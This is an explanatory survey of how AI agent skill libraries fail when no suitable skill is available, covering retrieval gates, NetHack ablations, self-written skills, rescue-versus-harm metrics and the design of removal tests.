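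Chen and colleagues tested three cutoffs with the model Qwen3.6-Plus on MobileWorld, a set of phone tasks. The model completed 55.2 percent of the tasks with a cutoff of 0.4, 69.5 percent with 0.6 and 66.7 percent with 0.8. The percentages fit a total of 105 tasks, so the model completed 15 fewer tasks with the loosest cutoff (0.4) than with 0.6, and three fewer with the strictest (0.8). The three-task difference could be chance.

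The system makes up to three attempts at each task. Without skills, the same model solved 62.8 percent of tasks at least once in three independent attempts. The system did worse than this baseline with the loosest cutoff, presumably because it reused skills that were only loosely related to the task.

A suitable cutoff also depends on which text the retriever compares. Chen and colleagues selected 12 cases in which reuse had already worked. The correct skill's score averaged 0.88 when the system compared short descriptions and 0.41 when it compared the skills' full text. With a cutoff of 0.6, the first method accepted all 12 skills and the second accepted only one. The first result is unsurprising given how the cases were chosen, but the drop to one shows that builders cannot carry a cutoff over from one index to another.

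### Checking hard requirements

A skill can closely resemble a problem and still lack something essential to solving it. *SKILLBROWSER* (Ye, Jiang and Guo, 2026) adds a check for this to its search tool. The solver searches with a structured request instead of the problem's text. The request describes the capability needed, which features are essential and which are only desirable, the format of the inputs and outputs, and what to exclude.

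The tool ranks skills by similarity and then subtracts penalties. One penalty applies if the request matches a situation listed as unsuitable for the skill, another if the skill has an excluded feature, and a third if it lacks an essential feature or cannot handle the input. The tool returns nothing if every candidate fails an essential requirement or none reaches a minimum score.

For the chessboard, if the solver's stated requirement is a way to prove that a tiling is impossible, the check should reject every card about counting tilings. Those cards would pass if the requirement were a way to cover a board with dominoes. The check therefore works best when the solver has already identified what kind of solution it needs. It can also reject a good skill with an incomplete description, such as a colouring card that mentions only bricks and boxes when the requirement specifies dominoes.

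In the published tests, removing the penalties these checks apply had a negligible effect on retrieval. One likely reason is their small weight. By default, embedding similarity counts ten times as much, so a one-point penalty offsets a difference of only 0.1 in similarity.

On ToolQA, a benchmark of tasks that need several tool calls, solvers searched in 383 of 500 runs. Every search returned five skills, including the 105 searches that missed the skill the task needed. But the library contained every needed skill, so these tests do not show how the tool would respond if the library lacked one.

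### Injecting a skill only when the solver needs one

Sha and colleagues recommend gap-aware injection, in which the system adds a skill only after detecting that the solver lacks some knowledge. This check covers the first of their three conditions for a skill to help, which is that the solver does not already have the knowledge.

A perfect detector would be enough for graceful failure, even with a poor retriever. An unsuitable skill can lower the score only on problems the solver would have solved alone, and the detector would withhold skills on exactly those problems. In practice, the detector would have to predict whether the solver's unaided answer would be right, and Sha and colleagues did not build one.

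SkillBrowser comes close to testing the idea because it lets the solver decide whether to search. A fixed text in the prompt explains how to use the search tool. Ye and colleagues compared this with a system that always injects results from the same tool, using two groups of problems from four benchmarks. The first group contained problems that the solver failed without a skill but solved with the right one, and the second contained problems that it solved either way.

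| Solver | Searched when a skill would help | Searched when it needed none | Accuracy when a skill would help, always inject → solver decides | Accuracy when it needed none, always inject → solver decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.9% | 66.5% | 67.1% → 67.1% | 85.4% → 95.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.3% | 77.4% | 77.4% → 76.2% | 95.8% → 99.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.0% | 88.2% | 77.1% → 85.3% | 95.1% → 98.2% |
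| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.3% | 45.1% | 72.4% → 46.2% | 93.6% → 98.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 43.4% | 74.5% → 26.2% | 93.7% → 97.4% |

Every solver did better on problems for which it needed no skill. Part of this improvement is built into the comparison, because the group contains only problems the solver had already solved alone. If it doesn't search, it mostly solves them again.

For the two solvers that seldom searched, the losses nearly equalled or exceeded the gains. GPT-5.4-mini gained about 40 problems in the group that needed no skill and lost about 38 in the group that needed one. Gemini gained about 29 and lost about 68. The other three solvers each had a net gain of roughly 70 to 120 problems. These counts exclude problems that the solver failed both with and without a skill, and those on which even the right skill did harm.

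Three of the five solvers searched more often when they needed no skill than when one would have helped. The mix of subjects partly explains this. Logic questions make up almost half of those that the right skill would have fixed for GPT-5.4-mini, but it searched on only 3 of these 70. It apparently treated them as ordinary reasoning that it could do alone, and it solved only eight.

Other systems train a model to decide whether to use a skill. Ye and colleagues describe one, SkillApt, which learns from matched runs with and without a skill. Such a model has the least training data for out-of-distribution problems, since few past runs resemble them.

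### What a stricter gate costs

All of these gates accept some unsuitable skills and reject some suitable ones. The table shows the trade-off for 1,000 invented problems. As in the earlier example, a suitable skill raises accuracy by 12 points and an unsuitable one lowers it by 4. The last two columns give the net change in problems solved when the top search result is suitable for 400 problems and when it is suitable for 100.

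| Gate | Suitable skills let in | Unsuitable skills let in | Net change, 400 suitable | Net change, 100 suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | +24 | −24 |
| Loose | 95% | 60% | +31 | −10 |
| Medium | 85% | 25% | +35 | +1 |
| Strict | 50% | 5% | +23 | +4 |
| Closed | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With 400 suitable results, the medium gate does best and the strict gate does slightly worse than no gate. With only 100, the strict gate does best. A builder who tunes the gate on familiar problems will therefore tend to make it too loose for unfamiliar ones.

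The earlier break-even point of 25 percent also applies to a single skill, so the system should inject a skill only if its chance of being suitable is higher than that. A similarity score does not give this chance directly, because the chance also depends on how often top results are suitable overall. Suppose a score of 0.6 is equally common among suitable and unsuitable top results. A skill with that score is then as likely to be suitable as the average top result. If 40 percent of top results are suitable, the system should inject the skill, but if only 10 percent are, it should reject it.

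### Playing NetHack with part of the library missing

Once a gate has rejected every skill, the result depends on what the solver can do without them. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tests this in NetHack, a text-based game in which the player explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels. The library contains 78 skills, each a Python program that carries out a whole activity, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. The alternative to a skill is a primitive, one of the game's basic commands, such as moving one square or dropping an object.

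These skills are actions, whereas the cards in TRS are advice. A solver that lacks a card can still write any solution, but an agent that can use only skills cannot do anything its skills don't cover. Cupiał and colleagues therefore compared skill-only control with mixed control, in which the agent can also use primitives.

With the full library, the model Gemma-4-31B made about equal progress under both. Progress is the estimated chance that a human player would eventually win, given the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the agent reached.

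| Control | Progress | Average deepest level | Tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills only | 3.21% | 4.06 | 1.8 million |
| Skills and primitives | 3.16% | 3.89 | 7.0 million |
| Primitives only | 1.45% | 1.05 | 12.7 million |

The researchers then removed one of five families of skills at a time and had the model play 64 games in each condition. The families were:

- exploration, navigation and searching
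- combat and tactics
- doors, terrain and special places
- picking up and wearing items
- food, prompts, recovery and clearing out items

Removing the exploration family hurt performance the most. That family includes the skills for using stairs, so without it a skill-only agent could hardly get any deeper. Mixed control generally lost less than skill-only control when a family was missing, but removing exploration still hurt it the most, followed by doors and terrain, and then combat. Primitives made up for part of the loss but did not guarantee recovery.

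The bottom row of the table helps explain why. The basic commands are enough to play the whole game, but the model hardly ever left the first level when it had only those commands. When no skill fits, basic commands are of limited use to a solver that cannot combine them well.

In one game under mixed control, GPT-5 successfully fell back on primitives, though slowly. The agent was in a closed vault, and a guard demanded that it drop its gold, but the library had no skill for dropping gold. The agent called the exploration skill, which did nothing. It also opened and cancelled unrelated menus, and walked north and back south. When the guard repeated the demand, the agent used primitives to drop all 650 gold pieces and walk out along the corridor before returning to the exploration skill.

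The software reports when a skill has taken no steps in the game, a sign to the agent that the skill does not fit. In another game, the ranged-combat skill reported that the agent had no suitable weapon. GPT-5 used primitives to throw a javelin it was carrying and killed the monster. Cupiał and colleagues selected both examples and do not report how often such recoveries succeed. They observe that GPT-5 sometimes switches to primitives too late or uses them aimlessly.

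Letting a model choose between skills and primitives can reduce its progress and make games more expensive, even when no skill is missing. Averaged over 14 models, mixed control achieved 95 percent as much progress as skill-only control but cost 2.3 times as much per game. Some weaker models did much worse with mixed control. Gemma3-12B's progress fell from 0.89 to 0.13 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 1.59 to 0.90 percent. Training on the game nearly closed the gap for Llama, which then reached 3.37 percent with mixed control and 3.45 percent with skills alone.

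### Writing a new skill for the task

An agent with no suitable skill can also try to write one. In EvoSkill-GUI, a new skill is a folder of short files containing a plan, alternative ways to find buttons on the screen, steps for recovering from unexpected events, and a record of past failures. The agent can edit these files while it works. After a failed attempt, the same model reviews a record of it in a separate session, without seeing the skill or the correct answer. The agent then revises the skill and tries again, up to two more times.

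Chen and colleagues built a library from 87 MobileWorld tasks and tested it on 30 others. They compared the system with three independent attempts without skills, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Search result | Tasks | Solved with EvoSkill-GUI | Solved without skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored skill above the cutoff | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| No skill above the cutoff | 14 | 10 | 5 |

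The agent solved twice as many of the 14 unmatched tasks when it wrote its own skills. With so few tasks, the five extra successes could be luck, but nothing suggests that the missing skills left the agent worse off. The gate made at least one clear mistake, giving an unrelated skill to one of the 16 matched tasks.

These results look better than those from SkillsBench, where agents that wrote their own skills scored below their no-skill baselines. The SkillsBench agents wrote their skills before trying the task, while EvoSkill-GUI revises a skill in response to what went wrong. That may account for the difference, although the tasks and models also differ.

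In one task, the agent had to find the total price of the three most expensive items in a shopping cart of 20. It looked at only part of the list and answered 2,657 instead of 13,186. After the review, it added a rule to count the items but gave the same wrong answer. It then recorded the mistake as a warning and got the right total on the third attempt. However, the published version of that warning includes the correct total, which the design is supposed to withhold. If the agent's copy included it too, the third attempt is little evidence that the agent had learned to solve the task.

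The review is a weak point. In a manual check of 143 of the model's judgements about failed tasks, 28 were wrong. At least four times, the model mistook a failure for a success and stopped too early. The system also has no final check to block an edit that makes a skill worse.

*Skills on the Fly* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillTTA, which writes a temporary skill for every new task. It keeps records of past attempts instead of a fixed set of skills. For each task, it retrieves the three most relevant records, and a model condenses them into a skill. The main tests used GPT-5.4-mini as the solver.

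| Added to the prompt | ALFWorld | SpreadsheetBench | BigCodeBench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.3% | 36.3% | 48.9% | 29.2% |
| Retrieved records | 83.6% | 42.2% | 49.7% | 32.4% |
| One fixed skill per benchmark (SkillOpt, using GPT-5.5) | 85.8% | 47.5% | 54.0% | 28.0% |
| Temporary skill written by GPT-5.4-mini | 81.4% | 45.5% | 54.7% | 35.6% |
| Temporary skill written by GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 61.0% | 64.5% | 38.4% |

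Temporary skills beat the no-skill baseline on all four benchmarks. When the solver's own model wrote them, the gains were moderate, and on ALFWorld's household tasks the raw records did slightly better. The gains were largest when GPT-5.5 wrote the skills, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger model reasoning about the task. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because temporary skills still beat fixed skills and repeated attempts at similar cost in a separate comparison where DeepSeek-V4-Flash filled every role.

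The method can recover details that a fixed skill would have left out, as long as the records contain them. It helps less when a problem needs a strategy that no record contains, because the records come from the same family of tasks as the new problem. For the chessboard, it would retrieve solved strip tilings, and the writing model might turn them into a recurrence fitted to the damaged board. That model would produce the colouring argument only if it had learned the idea in training or could derive it. Wang and colleagues also tune the instructions for writing skills separately on each benchmark, so an unfamiliar domain would have no tuned instructions.

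### When a solver drops its own best method

Every fallback ends with the solver relying on what it has already learned, and it may not use even that. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) studied a model that had learned a good method but stopped using it on harder problems, though the model was not using a skill library.

In Pang and Wang's puzzles, the model is given a short program that changes a string of digits, along with an output, and must find several inputs that produce it. Suppose the program replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 3141. The model can work backwards to find that the first digit of the input must be 3 or 8, the second 1 or 6, and so on. They call this derivation. The alternative is enumeration, which means guessing whole strings and checking them.

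In this invented example, 16 of the 10,000 possible strings are correct, or one in 625. With ten digits, only about one in 9.8 million is correct, while derivation just takes ten steps instead of four. Pang and Wang measure the size of such a search as

D = log(number of candidates / number of correct answers)

D is about 9.3 bits for four digits and 23.2 bits for ten, using base-2 logarithms. A derivation step rules out many more candidates than a wrong guess, which rules out only one.

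Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on final answers. The training puzzles had outputs of four to six digits and asked for two inputs. On new programs of the same difficulty, the model used derivation 85 percent of the time and scored about 90 percent.

Pang and Wang then made the puzzles harder in four ways. They asked for three to six inputs, lengthened the outputs to six to ten digits, did both, or used programs that change the length of the string. When only the number of inputs rose, accuracy stayed above 80 percent. On the other three sets, the model used derivation less than half the time. Its accuracy fell to 6 percent on the programs that change the string's length. In most failures, it kept guessing until it ran out of tokens.

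The model seems to have leaned towards a method before it had worked through the problem. A simple classifier could use the model's internal state at the start of its reasoning to predict, better than chance, whether the model would derive or enumerate.

Additional training on puzzles with exactly one answer nearly doubled the use of derivation on the harder sets and raised accuracy substantially. Those puzzles were not clearly harder than the originals, and they resembled the test puzzles less. The model used derivation most often when trained on three one-answer puzzles for every original puzzle, but it was most accurate when trained on an equal mix. With the three-to-one mix, it made more mistakes in carrying out the method, such as errors in modular arithmetic.

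Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a small, old model and the puzzles are artificial, so current solvers may be less prone to this. Still, a solver that succeeds on familiar problems may not choose the same method for a harder problem outside the library. A very general skill might be enough here. Advice to work backwards one digit at a time would teach the model nothing new, but it might prompt the model to use what it had already learned. Pang and Wang changed the training, not the prompt, so this remains untested.

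## Tests that would show whether such a system fails gracefully

So far, graceful failure has meant doing no worse than the no-skill baseline when the library has a coverage gap. A practical test has to measure more than average accuracy, because a system could match the baseline's accuracy while using twice as many tokens, or while failing problems the baseline solves and solving an equal number of others. The table gives four measurements, with example thresholds that a builder would adjust to the application.

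| Measured on uncovered problems | Example of a pass |
|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with the no-skill baseline | The 95 percent interval for the difference lies above −2 points |
| Cost, including searches and rejected skills | At most 10 percent more tokens than the baseline |
| Harms per rescue | About one or fewer |
| Gaps that the gate reports | At least 80 percent, with false reports on at most 15 percent of covered problems |

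The threshold is one harm per rescue because chance alone produces about that ratio. Two runs of the same solver without skills also disagree on some problems, about equally often in each direction.

A system that never injected a skill would easily pass the first three tests, so testing must also include problems the library covers. On those problems, a good system should keep most of the library's benefit.

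Common evaluations miss failures on problems the skill library does not cover because they report only an average or, like SkillsBench, supply a suitable skill for every task. Other studies compare a system only with other memory systems, or compare tasks where the solver used a skill with tasks where it did not.

### When skills only seem to help

Comparing tasks with and without a retrieved skill can give a misleading result, because the solver chooses when to search. In this invented example, it searches mostly on easier problems:

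| Problems | Number | Solved without skills | Solved with the library available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver retrieves a skill | 100 | 80 | 74 |
| The solver does not search | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Of the 100 problems for which the solver retrieves a skill, it solves 74 with the library and 80 without it, so the skills make it solve six fewer. The aggregate lift makes the skills look useful because it instead compares the 74 percent success rate on these problems with the 50 percent rate on the others, both measured with the library available, a difference of +24 points.

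Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, propose a measure that avoids this mistake. The solver attempts every task twice, once with a tool for searching the library and once without it. The Retrieval-Invoked Actual-Use Effect (RAE) uses only the tasks on which the search returned a skill:

RAE = (rescues − harms) / tasks with a retrieved skill

In the invented example, there might be 4 rescues and 10 harms, which gives (4 − 10)/100, or −6 points.

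Cho and Park gave 17 models a library of nine coding skills and tested them on short programming tasks from MBPP+ and HumanEval+. Each search returned the full text of three skills. Thirteen models retrieved skills often enough to count.

| Tasks | Models with negative / zero / positive RAE | Positive lift but negative RAE | Negative lift but positive RAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, first sample | 6 / 2 / 5 | 2 | 3 |
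| MBPP+, second sample | 11 / 2 / 0 | 6 | 0 |
| MBPP+, third sample | 10 / 0 / 3 | 2 | 1 |
| HumanEval+ | 7 / 2 / 4 | 0 | 3 |

The two measures had opposite signs in 17 of the 52 results. In ten of these, the lift made harmful skills look helpful, and in the other seven it made helpful skills look harmful.

Some of the lifts depend on very few tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a lift of +46.2 points on the third MBPP+ sample, but it retrieved a skill on 78 of the 80 tasks, so the lift compares those 78 with only two others. Its RAE of −23.1 points, from one rescue and 19 harms, is much better evidence.

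Results were worse in mathematics. Of the twelve models that retrieved a skill on at least ten problems from Math500, a set of competition-style questions, eleven had a negative RAE and one had an RAE of zero. Together, the twelve had 60 rescues and 197 harms. Llama-3.3-70B had a lift of +14.2 points but an RAE of −39.4.

The library was so small that many tasks probably had no suitable skill, which makes these results relevant to coverage gaps. However, the results do not separate covered tasks from uncovered ones. Most of the models are also old, and all ran without extended reasoning.

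Cho and Park then replaced the retrieved skills with other text for two models that had done badly.

| Text returned by the search | RAE, DeepSeek-V3.2 | RAE, Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite |
|---|---|---|
| The usual skills | −15.9 | −17.9 |
| Random skills | −15.1 | −15.4 |
| Deliberately wrong skills | −9.1 | −17.2 |
| Uninformative filler | −10.2 | −5.0 |

Random skills did about as much damage as the usual ones, and filler did some too. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from searching and reading extra text rather than from following bad advice. GPT-5.5 labelled the 85 harms for these two models and found no sign in 58 of the answers that the solver had used the skill. Human annotators agreed with it on 84 percent of a sample when deciding only whether the solver had engaged with the skill.

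RAE can also miss serious damage. Qwen2.5-7B never retrieved a skill on the mathematics problems, so it has no RAE, yet its accuracy fell by 65.8 points when the search tool was available. The tool's presence presumably disrupted how the model answered. A test of graceful failure should therefore count every uncovered problem, whether or not the solver retrieved anything.

### Having a library, loading a skill and following it

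*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how studies measure the effects of tools and skills, and argues that many apparent conflicts come from comparing different things. A solver with the tiling card in its library might never load it, might load it and ignore it, or might follow it and set up a recurrence. Each of these steps needs its own comparison.

To measure the effect of having a library, an experimenter runs the same tasks with and without it and counts all of them. The result includes side effects such as the time spent searching. Measuring the effect of loading a skill is harder. The experimenter has to stop a run when the solver is about to load the skill, then continue it once with the skill and once without. The experimenter has to judge from the solver's later actions whether it followed the skill.

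RAE does not isolate the effect of loading a skill, even though it compares results on the same tasks. Zhang gives a counterexample in which every run has a 50 percent chance of success, with or without skills. If the solver happens to search in exactly the runs that will succeed, its success rate in those runs is 100 percent, compared with 50 percent in separate runs without skills, so the RAE is +50 points. If the solver searched only in runs that would fail, the RAE would be −50 points, although the skills would still be harmless.

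Cho and Park used the same random seed for both runs of a task, but it is unclear how far this removes the selection problem. They also say that RAE is not an unbiased causal effect. Selection hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3.2, which retrieved a skill on 233 of 240 MBPP+ tasks, so its loss of 15.9 points is close to the overall effect of having the library.

Whether the system fails gracefully depends on how it performs compared with a solver without the library. The other comparisons help explain a failure. For example, Zhang suggests letting the solver see the names and descriptions of skills but not load their text. This would test Tank and Nama's explanation for the harms that occurred when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had not opened any skill.

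### What remains when both sides get the same budget

A library can also appear to help because the system using it does more computation. *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three systems that build libraries of functions or lemmas. One of them, LEGO-Prover, turns ordinary proofs into formal proofs that a computer can check. One group of its processes attempts the proofs while another writes lemmas for later use. Each round of attempts used 6 to 14 times as much computation as a round of the simpler baseline.

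| Solver | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, usual budget | LEGO-Prover, baseline's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 30.6% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 29.0% | 15.7% |

LEGO-Prover beat the baseline for four of the five solvers with its usual budget, but was clearly ahead only for Llama when limited to the baseline's budget. Because a smaller budget could leave the library too little time to fill up, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also gave the baseline more attempts. The baseline then generally matched or beat LEGO-Prover, again except with Llama.

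A test of whether the library explained Llama's result compared LEGO-Prover with and without lemma sharing between problems. It solved 30.9 percent of the problems without sharing and 29.0 percent with it, so reuse did not cause the gain. Across all five solvers, successful proofs used 346 of the supplied lemmas by name, but only four of these appeared in more than one proof. Most lemmas in the library had helped with only one problem.

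TroVE, which writes Python functions for mathematics and table questions, generates 15 solutions per problem. It beat its original baseline, which generated five, in 14 of 20 comparisons, but in only five when the baseline also generated 15. AgentOptimizer did reuse its functions, but it had no advantage even before any such correction. On geometry problems with GPT-4o, it scored 64.2 percent for $11.22, while the baseline scored 66.3 percent for $1.28.

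Extra computation can distort the results of a test of coverage gaps in the same way. If a system beats the baseline on problems for which it has no suitable skill, it may have done so by making more attempts. A control with no skills and the same token budget would show whether this explains the improvement.

Another useful control keeps the solver's past experience but removes the skills. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequences of 100 tasks in subjects such as law, finance and healthcare. Agents that started afresh on every task scored 0.469 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over three subjects and two models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents that kept their earlier work and feedback in the prompt averaged 0.585, and those that also wrote and revised skills averaged 0.582. The gain over starting afresh therefore seems to come from the retained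 context and feedback, since adding skills didn't raise the average score.

These scores exclude tasks on which the agent failed to produce a valid answer in at least one condition, which could hide some of the most important failures. With all tasks included, the averages are 0.465, 0.569 and 0.568, so the conclusion stays the same.

The averages hide a difference between types of task. On questions with one exact answer, the agent did better with skills in five of six comparisons and equally well in the sixth. On open-ended tasks, it did better without them in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help with fixed procedures but can keep the agent too close to earlier solutions.

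The tasks were ordered to encourage skill reuse. By one automatic measure, 69.5 percent of the eligible tasks needed at least one core skill that had already come up. Comparing results on these tasks with those on the rest would be a simple test of coverage gaps.

### Instructions that a benchmark never reaches

A benchmark built around skills may still test only part of each skill. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) split the 202 skills that accompany the SkillsBench tasks into 4,283 instructions. One tells the agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet. For each run, a language model judged whether the situation an instruction applies to had come up and, if so, whether the agent had followed the instruction. On a sample of 359 cases, the model agreed with human annotators 88.6 percent of the time about whether the situation had come up.

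On average over three runs per task, only 39 to 46 percent of the instructions were tested, depending on the agent. Tan and colleagues call this share skill coverage, which differs from a library's coverage. Even successful runs left roughly 40 to 50 percent of the instructions untested.

The untested part probably includes many instructions that matter for graceful failure. Warnings about poor fit will seldom matter when every task comes with suitable skills. For example, a warning against using the tiling card on a board with missing squares applies only if a test includes such a board. A test with deliberate gaps in the skill library could measure how often such warnings applied and whether the solver followed them.

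Recording which of a skill's instructions a run violated can help locate the cause of a failure. When a failed run had violated an instruction that seemed relevant to the failure, Tan and colleagues rewrote the skill to emphasise that instruction, without adding new information. The agents then solved an average of 16 percent of the tasks they had failed. Some of this improvement probably came from the second attempt alone, because the agents had failed each task only once.

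### Removing one strategy at a time

The most direct test creates a gap on purpose and changes as little else as possible. It could work as follows:

1. Label each problem with the strategies that solve it, rather than with its topic.
2. Choose one strategy, remove every source problem that uses it, and rebuild the library from the rest.
3. Check that no skill for the strategy remains, and that skills for similar-looking problems do.
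4. Have the solver attempt the strategy's test problems with the reduced library and without skills, several times each.
5. Run the same problems with the full library, with random skills, and with no skills but an equal token budget.
6. Repeat the test for other strategies, from the most common in the source corpus to the rarest.
7. Report the result for the worst strategy beside the mean.

In the chessboard example, the label would be "colouring argument", and the group would include the problem about packing bricks into a box. The experimenter would remove all colouring cards but keep those on counting domino tilings. Removing every card about dominoes too would make the test too easy, because the retriever would return something plainly irrelevant.

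Rebuilding the library is safer than deleting cards, because a merged card may contain part of the removed strategy. If the system writes temporary skills from past records, the test must also remove the relevant records. Removing only the card made from each test problem, as in *Scaffolding, Not Stronger Reasoning*, may leave other cards for the same strategy. Removing a whole family of skills, as Cupiał and colleagues did in NetHack, can remove several strategies at once.

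The experimenter should also set the gate's cutoff before creating the gap. Otherwise, they could easily choose a cutoff that suits the missing strategy, which a builder could not do for a real gap.

Each comparison answers a different question.

| Reduced library compared with | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| No skills | Whether the system does worse because of the gap |
| Full library | How much the removed skills had helped |
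| Random skills | Whether similar-looking advice does more harm than unrelated advice |
| No skills, equal token budget | Whether an apparent gain comes from extra computation |

The comparison with the full library also checks the test itself. If the full library does not help with these problems either, removing the skills has not created a new gap. This may happen often for rare strategies, because their cards can disappear or lose important details while the system builds the library.

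### Twenty rescues and 32 harms

Suppose the solver attempts each of 400 uncovered problems twice, once with the reduced library and once without skills. It solves 20 only with the library (rescues) and 32 only without it (harms). The change in accuracy is (20 − 32)/400, or −3 percentage points, and there are 1.6 harms per rescue.

McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce this result. It ignores the 348 problems on which both attempts succeeded or both failed. If the library made no difference, each of the other 52 would be equally likely to be a rescue or a harm, like the toss of a coin. A split of 20 to 32 or one more uneven, in either direction, has a probability of about 0.13:

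p = 2 × P(at most 20 heads in 52 tosses) ≈ 0.13

The 95 percent interval for the change runs from about −6.5 to +0.5 points, so the true loss could be twice the measured one, or there could be no loss. By the usual standard of 0.05, this is not good evidence of harm, but it does not show that the system fails gracefully either.

A larger sample would help. With 1,200 problems and the same rates, there would be 60 rescues and 96 harms, and p would be about 0.005. If the true loss is 3 points, a test needs about 1,130 problems for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Showing that a system is safe takes more problems. If the library does no harm but 13 percent of results still differ between the two runs, a test needs about 2,550 problems for an 80 percent chance that the whole confidence interval lies above −2 points.

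Some of the 32 harms could be due to chance. If a solver succeeds half the time on a problem, two independent attempts under identical conditions will look like a harm a quarter of the time, because the first succeeds and the second fails. Repeating each condition helps less than expected. Zhang calculates that with three attempts per condition and no real effect, about 34 percent of such problems would still show a lower success rate with the library.

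Running the no-skill baseline twice shows how many differences to expect from chance. If each run solves 18 or 19 problems that the other misses, then most of the 32 harms may be ordinary variation between runs, like that which Jayaram and colleagues saw on AppWorld.

A rare strategy is unlikely to have 400 test problems of its own. A test can combine strategies instead, for example by removing 40 in turn and testing ten problems for each. However, results on problems that need the same strategy tend to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, the 400 problems provide about as much information as 210 independent ones. McNemar's test would then overstate the evidence, so the analysis should treat each strategy as a unit.

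Small groups also make the worst result misleading. Suppose the library has no effect on any of the 40 strategies, and 13 percent of results differ by chance. The worst strategy would typically appear to lose about 25 points with ten problems per strategy, and about 8 points with 100. An experimenter can check the worst strategy by testing it again on new problems.

### Larger problems, new combinations and new ideas

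The 2025 benchmark *OMEGA* offers a way to build such tests in mathematics. It has 40 problem generators, each designed around one strategy, so every problem comes labeled with its strategy. Each generator can produce as many problems as a test needs.

Sun and colleagues used these generators to test models after additional training, but the same three kinds of problem could test a skill library. Exploratory problems are larger versions of familiar ones, compositional problems combine known methods, and transformative problems look familiar but need a different method.

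One of the transformative problems is to solve

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

The training problems on polynomials teach the model to list possible fractions and try each one. That fails here, because no fraction solves the equation. The useful idea is to substitute x = t − 2/t, which turns it into

t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4

This equation is quadratic in t⁵, with solutions t⁵ = 8 and t⁵ = −4, which both give x ≈ 0.196. To test a skill library on this problem, a tester would remove the card on the substitution and keep the card on trying fractions as a distractor.

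Sun and colleagues also require the familiar problems to be hard enough for the model to learn from them. This requirement matters less for a skill library, which can store a method whether or not the solver needs help with it.

Their training results also show how a familiar method can get in the way. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 70 percent of the transformative matrix-rank problems. Training on ordinary rank problems raised its accuracy on those problems by 56 points but lowered its accuracy on the transformative ones by 30. An injected skill might have a similar effect, although it does not change the model's parameters.

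To test new combinations, the library should contain both skills but no source problem that needs them together. The solver should first show that it can use each skill alone, then attempt the combined problems without skills, with either skill, and with both. Another condition could replace one of the two skills with one for a neighbouring topic. Sun and colleagues made a similar swap in their training data. The original pairs had produced gains of 7.5 and 15 points on combined problems, and the swap reduced the gain substantially. If swapping a skill from the library made no difference to the solver's results, the benefit would probably not come from combining those particular skills.

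Later work has raised scores on *OMEGA*, but not always on problems that required strategies new to the model. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), a model that learned from varied solutions solved 45.4 percent of 500 out-of-distribution problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 39.4 percent for a model that learned from similar solutions. Both models had also trained on other problems from the out-of-distribution set, so although the test problems were new, their types may not have been. A removal test would have to exclude such overlap.

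### Problems that do not fit the test

Many problems can be solved in more than one way. A computer can find x ≈ 0.196 by trying decimals, so removing the substitution card creates a gap only if the question asks for an exact answer. The damaged chessboard problem can also be solved by the long row-by-row count. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy on one group of transformative problems rose by 10 points after training, but the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on the simpler cases.

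One remedy is to list every practical strategy for a problem and count the problem as uncovered only if the library lacks all of them. Another is to read a sample of successful solutions and check which strategy the solver used. If the solver often succeeds with a strategy that is still in the library, the problem does not belong in the test.

People and models may also disagree about whether two skills describe the same strategy. Guan and colleagues matched equivalent skills with two automatic methods, one based on embeddings and one on a language model. Both methods matched only 18 percent of the pairs that at least one of them matched. A test that used only one of these methods to decide which skills to remove could leave a suitable skill in the library or remove an unrelated one. Two people should therefore label the problems and skills independently. The main result can use the cases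 they agree on, and a separate analysis can show whether the disputed cases change the conclusion.

The solver may also know the removed strategy already, as current models know the chessboard puzzle. Problems it knows how to solve are best for testing whether a misleading card can throw it off, but we learn little from them about how it copes when it has no method of its own.

Problems that the solver never solves can show whether the gate reports the gap in the skill library and how many tokens the system wastes, but not whether a skill does harm. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) illustrates how few problems may fall between these and the ones the solver can already solve. Of 100 transformative problems from *OMEGA*, the original 7-billion-parameter model could already solve 42, and no version of it could solve another 34. That left only about 24 that could show a difference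 between training methods.

Invented problems give testers more control over what the solver knows. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote new puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colours on a tape. They also created a new programming language for the solutions, so no model could have learned either the puzzles or the language from existing text. Qwen3-4B solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. After two stages of reinforcement learning, the first of which gave credit for partly correct programs, it solved nearly all of them.

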